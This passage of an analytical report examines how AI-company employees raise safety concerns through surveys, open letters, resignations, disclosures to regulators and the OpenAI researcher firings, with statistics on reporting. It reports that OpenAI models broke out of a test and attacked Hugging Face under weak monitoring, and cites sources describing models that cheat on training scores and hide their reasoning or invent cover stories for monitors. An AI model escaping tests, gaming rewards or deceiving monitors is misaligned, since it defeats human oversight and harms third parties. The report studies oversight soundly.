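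AIWI has since opened another survey, developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes about ten. The survey covers awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how staff evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

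An anonymous survey open to anyone with a link needs some way to keep outsiders out. AIWI says it will use four:

- it recruits through entry points that give a first indication of where people work;
- it looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey;
- it asks questions about small details that only insiders should know;
- it removes contradictory answers afterwards.

These checks should stop a casual impostor, but they would be less effective against a recent ex-employee or a current employee who answered twice. Requiring a work email address would be more reliable, but it would also put off the people who most need anonymity.

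AIWI's privacy promises aren't entirely consistent. It advertises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean that it records timing and navigation but not device or location, though an employee who is already nervous might not assume that.

AIWI plans a report but does not seem to have published any results from this survey either. The listed topics don't include whether respondents have seen a problem and what they did about it, so the survey may not show how often staff who see a problem report it. It also won't show which company has the biggest problem, because AIWI says it doesn't compare or rank companies. This probably makes staff more willing to answer, since they don't have to worry about making their employer look bad.

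The companies themselves have published very little survey evidence about raising concerns. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI's safety framework includes employee surveys, but they cover future developments in AI, such as gains in capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains companies' own answers to questions such as who oversees their whistleblowing systems. A company can describe its reporting channel accurately without knowing whether staff trust it. On its campaign page *AI Companies*, AIWI asks companies to publish evidence of that trust, such as results from anonymous staff surveys. None of the six companies AIWI assessed in 2025 had published information on how well its system worked.

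### Who answers, and what they may fear

In all of these surveys, people chose whether to answer, and in most of them nobody knows how many chose not to.

| Survey | How people came to answer | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Paid volunteers on a research website | Unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues | Email, with a one in ten chance of a $250 gift card | 17% |
| Widder and colleagues | Posts on social media and programming sites, and a meetup | Unknown |
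| BCS | Invitation to all UK members | About 2% |
| AIWI, first survey | Links through its own network, then a public call | Unknown |

The BCS figure is a rough one, which assumes that nearly all of its 70,000 members are in the UK.

Even when the response rate is known, a survey's estimate can be far off. If 31% of the researchers who answered the 2019 survey would have resigned or threatened to, the figure for everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who ignored the email would have done so, to 88%, if all of them would have. The true figure is presumably much nearer the middle, and Zhang and colleagues found no worrying differences in background between those who answered and those who didn't. But they couldn't compare the two groups' willingness to resign.

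The organiser can also affect who takes part. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and its *Call on AI Companies* reports that every insider AIWI had spoken to supported this. The idea may be that popular, or people who dislike the campaign may not talk to the campaigners.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor themselves with outside reviewers because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement or because everyone at the company benefits when a model is released. Both reasons would also apply to surveys.

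Even learning about whistleblowing procedures can feel risky. One respondent to AIWI's first survey found it uncomfortable to ask about their company's procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when employees took training on them. If that is true, employees can't use the training to help them decide whether to raise a concern without revealing their interest to their managers.

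Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous, because the group is so small. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most serious risks to spot them. If Maya described her failed evaluation in a comment box, her manager would probably recognise it, whatever software collected the answer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a larger group and still declined to release individual answers, partly because readers might have been able to identify the researchers who responded.

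Uneasy people may also drop out of a survey before their unease is recorded. In the software survey, 82% said they were comfortable sharing what they had noticed about their employer. But 59 people started the survey and then withdrew, compared with the 217 whose answers counted. Some of the 59 probably left out of boredom rather than discomfort.

These pressures can bias results in opposite directions. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 distrust its internal channels. A campaign group runs a survey, and 10% of the distrustful staff answer it, compared with 4% of the others. That gives 30 distrustful answers out of 58, or 52%. The company then runs its own survey. Many of the distrustful staff doubt that it is anonymous, so 40% of them answer, compared with 70% of the others. That gives 120 distrustful answers out of 610, or 20%. The true figure is 30%, and the company's survey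 comes closer to it only because of the response rates chosen for this example.

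## What AI staff have done, and what it cost them

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the pace of AI development. About two months later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled information. For most other recorded acts by AI staff, the personal consequences fall somewhere between those of signing a letter and being fired. Far more people have taken actions with minor consequences than with serious ones.

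### Signing a letter

The signers of the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Nolan reported more than 1,200 the next day (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later (2026).

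Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI later fired, wrote in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI employees. That is about 8% of the company's staff if it had 5,000 employees in July, or about 5% if it had 8,000. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter.

Signing the open letter carried little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI also put out a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying the world may one day need to pace the rate of AI advancement. When an engineer signs a letter her boss has also signed, we learn what she thinks but not what she would do if her boss disagreed.

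The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 was riskier to sign. Its signers wanted protection from retaliation for sharing concerns about serious risks, and said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking outside their companies (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Only 13 people signed, and six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

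About a hundred times as many people signed the 2026 letter as the 2024 one. AI had become far more capable by then, and more staff may have become worried. But the 2024 letter criticised the signers' own employers, while the 2026 letter had their employers' support. That could also explain much of the difference, even if neither the staff nor their views had changed.

| Letter | Signatures | People who could have signed | Known resignations over the issue |
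|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 85,000 | About 12 |
| OpenAI staff for Sam Altman's return, 2023 | More than 700 | About 770 | 4, all before the letter |
| "Right to warn", 2024 | 13 | Current and former staff of several companies | Some signers had already left |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,324 | Unknown | Unknown |

### From a signature to a resignation

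Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, about 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to withdraw. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned in protest by mid-May.

A year later, in the survey of machine-learning researchers described earlier, 42% of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation took it on. The same share of the Maven signers would be about 1,700 people. Comparing that figure with the dozen who resigned is unfair in several ways. Analysing footage is less objectionable than building weapons, some people may have privately threatened to resign, and others may have left without giving a reason. Google also announced on 1 June that it would not renew the contract, which removed the reason to resign. Still,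 the count of a dozen would have to be far too low for the two figures to be close.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within five days, so it is not known how many would have left. The only people known to have quit over the dismissal before the letter were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and three senior researchers, who later returned.

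Those 700 signatures don't show how many OpenAI staff would resign over safety. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in doubt while Altman was gone. With over 90% of staff signing, it may also have taken more courage not to sign.

Letters can also make it easier for others to act later. In early 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", after Anthropic had rejected the US government's terms for military use of its models. The signers wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). That fits the Palermo experiment, in which most students refused an unethical request after watching two others object. But hearing about an absent student's refusal had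 little effect in that experiment, and seeing a list of names at another company may be more like hearing about a refusal than watching one. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over her own company's agreement with the Pentagon.

### Warning executives

Warnings that staff raise inside AI companies rarely become public, but an important one at OpenAI did. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures (Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened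 *New York Times* report).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said the company had slowed some research and recognised that it needed to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting.

The warning seems to have been justified. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The monitors were built after the attack, which gave them an advantage in detecting it, so this doesn't prove that acting on the emails would have prevented the breach.

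Two people escalated, but nobody has said how many knew that the monitoring was weak. Everyone who ran the tests could have noticed. Some may have raised it in meetings, or relied on the two who wrote the emails, like the doctors who thought someone else was dealing with an unfit colleague. The two also seem to have spoken to the newspaper afterwards. If so, they raised the problem internally first and went outside when that failed, like most of the insiders who have won SEC awards.

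### Refusing work

Documented refusals to do work are rarer than letters. In June 2018 Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. Google postponed the feature. The nine had skills that were hard to replace and many colleagues who agreed with them, so they would have been difficult for Google to punish.

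Google responded more harshly in April 2024, when staff occupied its offices in protest at Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. It fired 28 people within days and more later, and said they had disrupted other employees' work. A sit-in is harder for an employer to tolerate than a declined task, and the two cases show how much the form of an objection can affect the consequences for staff. Because the forms differed, the cases don't show that refusing became more dangerous between 2018 and 2024.

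Most refusals are probably invisible to outsiders. For example, an engineer who asks to move to another team rarely gives journalists anything to report. In the 2019 survey, 75% of those who opposed weapons work said they would avoid the project, which would leave no record.

### Talking to journalists

In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that cheat to earn higher scores in training and that hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

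The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and others favoured using the best models only inside the companies. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the risks or would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even when that is costly. It said it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow more security work.

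Mills's "more than two dozen sources" include people outside the companies, and Mills doesn't say how many were employees, so the number of whistleblowers is unknown. Even 30 employees would be a tiny fraction of the staff at two companies that employ thousands. But a reporter can contact only so many people, so that fraction is weak evidence of how many staff share the fear. It is also unclear whether the sources had taken their fears to managers first.

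Employees who give anonymous interviews face no consequences unless their employer finds out, in which case they may lose their careers. Some employees said much the same thing under their own names. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", while quoting an essay by Amodei. As with the July letter, the chief executive had already made the same point.

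### Resigning

Staff who resign over safety give up a salary and usually some shares, though many find another job quickly. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic within two weeks. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week without criticising OpenAI and soon founded his own company. OpenAI dissolved the team after they left.

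In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the about 30 people working on long-term AI safety at OpenAI had left. He had left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. This is one of the few cases with estimates of both how many staff acted and how many could have, but the figures come from a critic of the company, and people also leave because they get better offers or are tired. If half of those who left did so over safety, about a quarter of the group resigned on principle.

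AI staff resign for very different reasons, as the departures of February 2026 show. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular failure, and he planned to study poetry. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained in the *New York Times* that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people had confided so much in it. Two co-founders of xAI also left that week, and neither gave safety as the reason.

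Only Hitzig's public statement identified a decision that someone at the company could reverse, though news coverage tended to group these departures together. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, the others were "exit" (leaving) without much "voice" (pressing for change).

### Complaining to regulators

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, went through nearly every stage of escalation in a few months. In December 2023 he reported internally that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures in response to innocent requests. When Microsoft kept it on sale, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which he took down after the company's lawyers told him to. He then wrote to US senators, and in March 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission. Within days Microsoft blocked some of the requests he had complained about. He still worked there when the letter to the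 commission became public.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. They alleged that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards and get permission before telling regulators what they knew. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. Someone at a rival company has also testified publicly. A video in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) calls this person an "Anthropic whistleblower".

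### The dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning visible. Wang helped run the programme for making the case that a model is safe.

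OpenAI first said an investigation had found that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026)). A week later it called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It has also denied backing away from its safety commitments (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

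The three researchers say that they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their open letter they give a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak's job required close contact with outside investigators, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for this while the investigation was under way.
- Balesni kept his managers informed, believed that senior people supported his work, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
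- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for its removal, but the IT department didn't act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking a story about less transparent AI models to The Information, a technology news site. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

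OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't decide between the two accounts. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little about people it has fired, and publishing the details could expose the information it wanted to protect, so its silence doesn't prove a pretext. The researchers' sincerity doesn't settle whether they broke a rule. Both sides could be partly right if norms that had been loose for years suddenly became strict. The three researchers describe something like this when they write that nobody at OpenAI now knows where the line is.

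OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive material, and had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team, in 2021 for moving confidential files out of the company. She had been criticising its treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru.

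Critics think companies in such cases are looking for an excuse to silence people who worry about safety. But these people may also share more with outside experts, and so break confidentiality rules more often, without any manager wanting to silence them. Either way, employees considering asking an outsider for advice have reason to expect trouble. The ranking at the start of this report placed escalation well below external disclosure in risk to the employee, but the three researchers say they thought they were doing their jobs and didn't know they were taking a risk.

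Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

### Equity, contracts and a small profession

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, often on condition that they stay for several years. Suppose Maya will receive $4 million in shares if she keeps her job. Even a 5% chance of being fired for escalating would cost her an expected $200,000, more than four times what Nadia, the accountant facing the same kind of decision, stood to lose. But someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign, and Anthropic staff should find selling easier now that the company has gone public.

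Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The promise itself was confidential. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause should not have existed. The company dropped the clause, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

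He believed that refusing would cost him a fortune, though in the end it cost him little. That makes his refusal better evidence of commitment than almost anything else in the record. It also suggests that the clause kept other people silent. Nobody knows how many signed, or how many of them would otherwise have spoken about a safety problem.

There are also few employers. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Reputations, good and bad, spread quickly in a field this small, and Leike's quick move to Anthropic shows that a public critic can appeal to a rival company. But someone whose skills are useful mainly for building products, or who needs a visa, may have fewer employers to choose from.

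### Published policies and the law

A written policy sets out where employees can take a concern and what the company promises in return. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading company that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI did so in 2024, after the dispute over its contracts, so the policy was in place when the two employees sent their emails and when the company fired the three researchers. It could not have settled the researchers' question of how freely staff may talk to outside safety experts as part of their work, which they asked OpenAI to answer in writing.

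California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main US law written for AI whistleblowers. State law already protected employees who report illegal acts. SB 53 adds protection, even if the company has broken no law, for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update people who use it on the status of their reports.

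*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that reduced the number of people the law protects. As enacted, it protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes Maya. The law excludes contractors, and it may also exclude a product engineer who sees the same failed evaluation as Maya.

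The law also protects only disclosures to certain people, chiefly the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Talking to METR or a nonprofit researcher doesn't appear to qualify, so SB 53 may not have protected the disputed contacts even if everything the three OpenAI researchers say is true. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

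Federal protection depends mostly on whether a concern fits an older law. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act covers employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud, so it now protects Anthropic staff who report that they believe the company has misled investors about safety. It doesn't protect someone who reports that an honestly described model is too dangerous to release. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of AI dangers that aren't illegal. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the OpenAI dismissals show why companies shouldn't be left to supervise themselves, though as the founder of AIWI he has long campaigned for stronger protection.

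The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as staff, and lets them report directly to a public authority. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the report still has to concern a breach of the Act, and most staff at the leading companies work in the United States, where European protection against dismissal may be hard to use.

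### The people and concerns missing from the record

Nearly everything above became public because something went wrong. When a manager listens to a concern and fixes the problem, the news rarely covers it. Suppose staff at a lab escalate 50 concerns in a year, managers resolve 40 of them, and two of the ten they ignore reach a newspaper. The public would hear the same thing if managers had resolved only five and two of the other 45 had reached a newspaper. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was only a partial exception, because OpenAI had invited METR in.

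In almost every case, we don't know how many people saw the problem. For example, two employees emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring, which is a reporting rate of 100% if only they had noticed the problem, but 4% if 50 people had.

No one asked these people about their commitments in advance either. The closest substitute is a paper the three researchers had started before joining OpenAI, with two of them as lead authors, which called on the industry to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The reason they give for their later firing is close to what they had argued in the paper. But testing whether such a paper predicts anything would require following all its authors, including those who have had no trouble with an employer, and comparing them with similar researchers who never signed.

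Departures also change the group that remains. In a hypothetical safety team of 100, 40 people are very worried and 60 are less so. If they saw a serious problem, 70% of the very worried and 30% of the others would report it, so the expected reporting rate is 46%. After 20 of the very worried resign, the rate is 40%, although no one who stayed has changed their mind. New hires who know why the others left may be even less worried than those who stayed.

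Departures may also change how willing the remaining staff are to speak up. Korbak and colleagues fear that their dismissal has made their former coworkers afraid to speak, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Staff might instead become more outspoken after losing people they respected, or because they think nobody else is left to object.

Employees can also stay silent and be sincere in their commitments. An employee may have seen the same test results as Axios's sources and concluded, as some of those sources did, that the remaining problems are fixable. Many who signed "Pacing the Frontier" presumably went on training models. That is consistent with what they signed, because they asked for the ability to slow down if it became necessary, and they may not think it is necessary yet. Others may believe that a careful person does more good by staying at the company. Outsiders can't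 distinguish these employees from those who are worried and afraid to say so.

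## What an attitude survey at an AI lab can show

Suppose a lab wants to reassure outsiders, so it asks all its employees how strongly they favour reporting a failed safety evaluation and publishes the results, which show a high average score. Readers might hope to learn which employees would speak up, or how likely a serious problem is to reach someone who can fix it. A few calculations show how much the scores could help with either question.

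### Ranking employees by their answers

A correlation is easier to picture as a probability. Assume that survey scores and people's actual readiness to report both follow a bell curve, and that the two together form what statisticians call a joint normal distribution. Someone above the median on one will then also be above the median on the other with this probability:

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Here r is the correlation, and the arcsine is in radians. The table applies the formula to correlations from earlier sections.

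| Correlation | Where it comes from | Chance of being above the median on both, given one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | 50% |
| 0.14 | Concern for others and reporting, US federal employees | 54% |
| 0.20 | Judging a hospital's conduct wrong and choosing to disclose it | 56% |
| 0.30 | Average for attitudes and behaviour, mostly health | 60% |
| 0.53 | Intentions and behaviour, Sheeran's 2002 synthesis | 68% |

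The formula also gives the chance that, of two employees picked at random, the one with the higher score is more willing to report. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) trace this use to a 1994 paper by Dunlap, who illustrated it with the heights of fathers and sons. In Karl Pearson's 1896 data, those heights correlated at 0.40, so the taller of two fathers had the taller son about 63% of the time. An employee's attitude probably predicts reporting less well than a father's height predicts his son's.

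People differ in how ready they are to report a concern. If this readiness correlates with survey scores at 0.30 and 40% of those who see a problem report it, about 49% of observers in the top half of the scores will report, compared with 31% in the bottom half. A manager therefore couldn't count on every high scorer to report, since about half would not.

### The federal result in percentages

The survey of US federal employees, which covered real reports, had similar results. Dungan and colleagues found that each extra point of concern for others multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32. Among the observers they analysed, 57% had reported, which is odds of about 1.33 to 1. The standard deviation of concern for others was 0.91 points, so a difference of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.29 (1.32^0.91).

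One standard deviation above average: 1.33 × 1.29 ≈ 1.71 to 1, or 63%

One standard deviation below average: 1.33 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.03 to 1, or 51%

If we pair one observer from each level and the two decide independently, only the one who cares more reports in about 31% of pairs, and only the one who cares less reports in 19%. In the other half, both report or both keep quiet.

These percentages assume that someone with average concern for others reports at the overall rate, and that the two people are the same on the other 13 factors. They also depend on a standard deviation from a table that seems to contain errors, and on values that people described after they had reported or stayed silent.

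The gap of 12 percentage points is uncertain even if all of that is right. Dungan and colleagues give a range of 1.20 to 1.45 for the odds ratio, but they seem to have added the margin of error to the odds ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Using the logarithm gives 1.17 to 1.50, which corresponds to a gap of 7 to 18 points.

### When almost everyone scores high

A lab may hire mainly people who already care about safety. That could be good for safety, but it makes differences between employees' scores less useful for predicting who will report. If u is the spread of attitudes at the lab divided by the spread in the wider group in which researchers measured the correlation, the correlation at the lab is:

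r′ = ur ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

As an illustration, suppose the correlation is 0.30 in the wider group and the lab's staff vary half as much:

r′ = (0.5 × 0.30) ÷ √(1 − 0.09 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.16

At the lab, attitudes explain about 2.4% of the variance in readiness instead of 9%, and someone with an above-median attitude score has a 55% chance of being above the median on readiness, instead of 60%. The formula assumes that a one-point difference in attitude matters as much at the lab as elsewhere, so the prediction is worse only because large differences in attitude are rare there.

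Scores can also bunch together because the question is too easy to agree with. In that case, a harder question could reveal differences between staff that the survey missed. If staff really are alike, better wording won't help, and the lab would do better to study how their situations differ.

A correlation involving a yes-or-no variable also depends on how common each answer is, as McGrath and Meyer warn in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*. In the 2003–04 survey of US doctors, for example, nearly everyone accepted the duty to report unfit colleagues, so the answers could hardly help identify those who had failed to report one.

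### The chance that somebody reports

For safety, it often matters less who reports than whether anyone does. If n people see a problem and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three observers at 50% each, this is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A regulator might find that reassuring.

But people who work together share a manager and a deadline, and they remember what happened to the last person who complained. In a second illustration, half of all workplaces are open, and each observer in them has a 90% chance of reporting. The other half are fearful, and each observer has a 10% chance, so the average is still 50%. With three observers, at least one reports 99.9% of the time in the open workplaces but only 27% of the time in the fearful ones, for an average of about 64%.

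| Observers | Every workplace at 50% | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

A survey that reports only an average can't distinguish the two columns. It can also make a less useful improvement look as good as a more useful one. Raising the rate in the open workplaces from 90% to 100% lifts the average from 50% to 55%, but with three observers it barely changes the chance that somebody reports. A lab therefore gains very little by training the staff who are already most willing to report. Raising the rate in the fearful workplaces from 10% to 20% lifts the average by the same amount, but it increases the chance that somebody reports from 64% to 74%.

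### When each person waits for the others

People can also be less likely to report a problem because others know about it. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students alone in small rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Then one of the other participants, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure. The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to get help.

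| Others the student thought were listening | Students who reported before the victim was cut off | Chance that at least one person in such a group would have |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

The last column uses the formula above, which Darley and Latané give in a footnote. Five witnesses would have been no more likely than one to provide help, because each was so much less likely to act. If all five had acted as readily as the students who thought they were alone, help would have been almost certain.

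The groups contained only 13 to 26 students each, so the near-perfect balance is partly luck. Believing there were other witnesses mainly delayed students' reports. By the end of the six minutes allowed, everyone who thought they were the only witness had reported, and so had 62% of those who thought four others were listening. With five such witnesses, the chance that at least one reports is 99%. But delay can do harm, because a safety problem that somebody would eventually report may go unreported in the week before a release.

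The students also filled in personality scales after the emergency, including one on social responsibility, but none of these predicted how quickly they reported it. Of 16 measures of personality and background, only the size of the community a student grew up in had a significant correlation, and one such result in 16 is about what chance would produce. With only about 65 students, the researchers could have missed a weak correlation, but they did detect an effect of the number of listeners.

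Many of those who didn't report had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do. Students who believed others were listening said this had made no difference to what they did. An employee answering a survey could be just as unaware of how other people's presence affects them.

Hussain, Shu and colleagues found in *The voice bystander effect* (2019) that the more people knew about a problem at work, the less willing each was to raise it. This held even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe and thought speaking up would help. They studied teams at a large electronics company and ran two experiments. According to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the company study covered 132 employees and their managers, and the experiments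 covered 163 students and 440 working adults. Staff at an AI lab could therefore say in a survey that they feel safe speaking up and trust that it would help, yet still not report problems they all know about.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where coworkers get on well with managers, and found support for this. When Maya's teammates all talk easily with the head of research, each can assume that another has mentioned the failed evaluation.

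In an experiment with real money, disclosure was less likely overall when a second person also had the information. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, had one player divide a pot, and only some of the other players, the insiders, knew its size. Close to 60% of insiders revealed the size when nobody else could. When another insider could also reveal it and neither had anything to gain, the share fell to 20%. If two insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 36% (1 − 0.8²). There was no such drop when insiders stood to gain from speaking up.

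*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared, and sometimes reversed, in violent or dangerous emergencies. It also cites a study of security footage from three countries, which found that somebody intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. But that figure is for the whole crowd, and each person in it may still be unlikely to intervene. If ten bystanders each independently had a 20% chance of intervening, at least one would do so 89% of the time.

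Reporting at an AI company probably resembles the cases in which other witnesses discourage people from acting. A failed evaluation poses no visible danger to anyone in the room, and people who report it risk their careers rather than physical harm. The effect may also require clear evidence. In *Reporting Fraud*, an experiment with managers, participants were less willing to report when others also knew, but only if the evidence was strong. How personally responsible they felt helped explain the difference. Naming one person who must report each failed evaluation would assign that responsibility directly, without requiring anyone to become more committed to ethics.

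### What different questions are good for

A survey can ask about values, intentions, trust or past events, and the answers have different uses.

| Kind of question | Example | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General values | "I care about AI being safe" | Describing what staff endorse | Almost everyone agrees |
| Specific intentions | "Would you tell the head of research about a failed evaluation if your manager objected?" | Finding situations in which people expect to stay silent | People misjudge what they would do |
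| Trust in channels | "If you reported a problem, would the safety team act on it?" | Finding obstacles the lab can remove | Most people have never used the channel |
| Past events | "Did you see a problem? Whom did you tell? What happened?" | Estimating the reporting rate | Few observers, who may hide their silence |

A lab that can ask only a few questions should ask about past events first, because only those answers give a reporting rate. Those answers are also somewhat harder to embellish. Fischer and Gollwitzer point out that someone who falsely claims to have reported a problem is lying, while someone who says they would report one may just be optimistic.

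Small samples limit what even these questions can show. If only 50 employees saw a problem and 20 of them reported it, the observed reporting rate would be 40%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%.

### Getting honest answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, use a wider term, sensitivity bias, because people may also hide the truth to avoid punishment. They argue that it occurs only when all of the following hold:

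- the respondent has someone in mind who might judge the answer, possibly themselves;
- the respondent thinks that person could learn or guess it;
- the respondent thinks that person prefers a particular answer;
- the respondent expects to pay for giving a different one.

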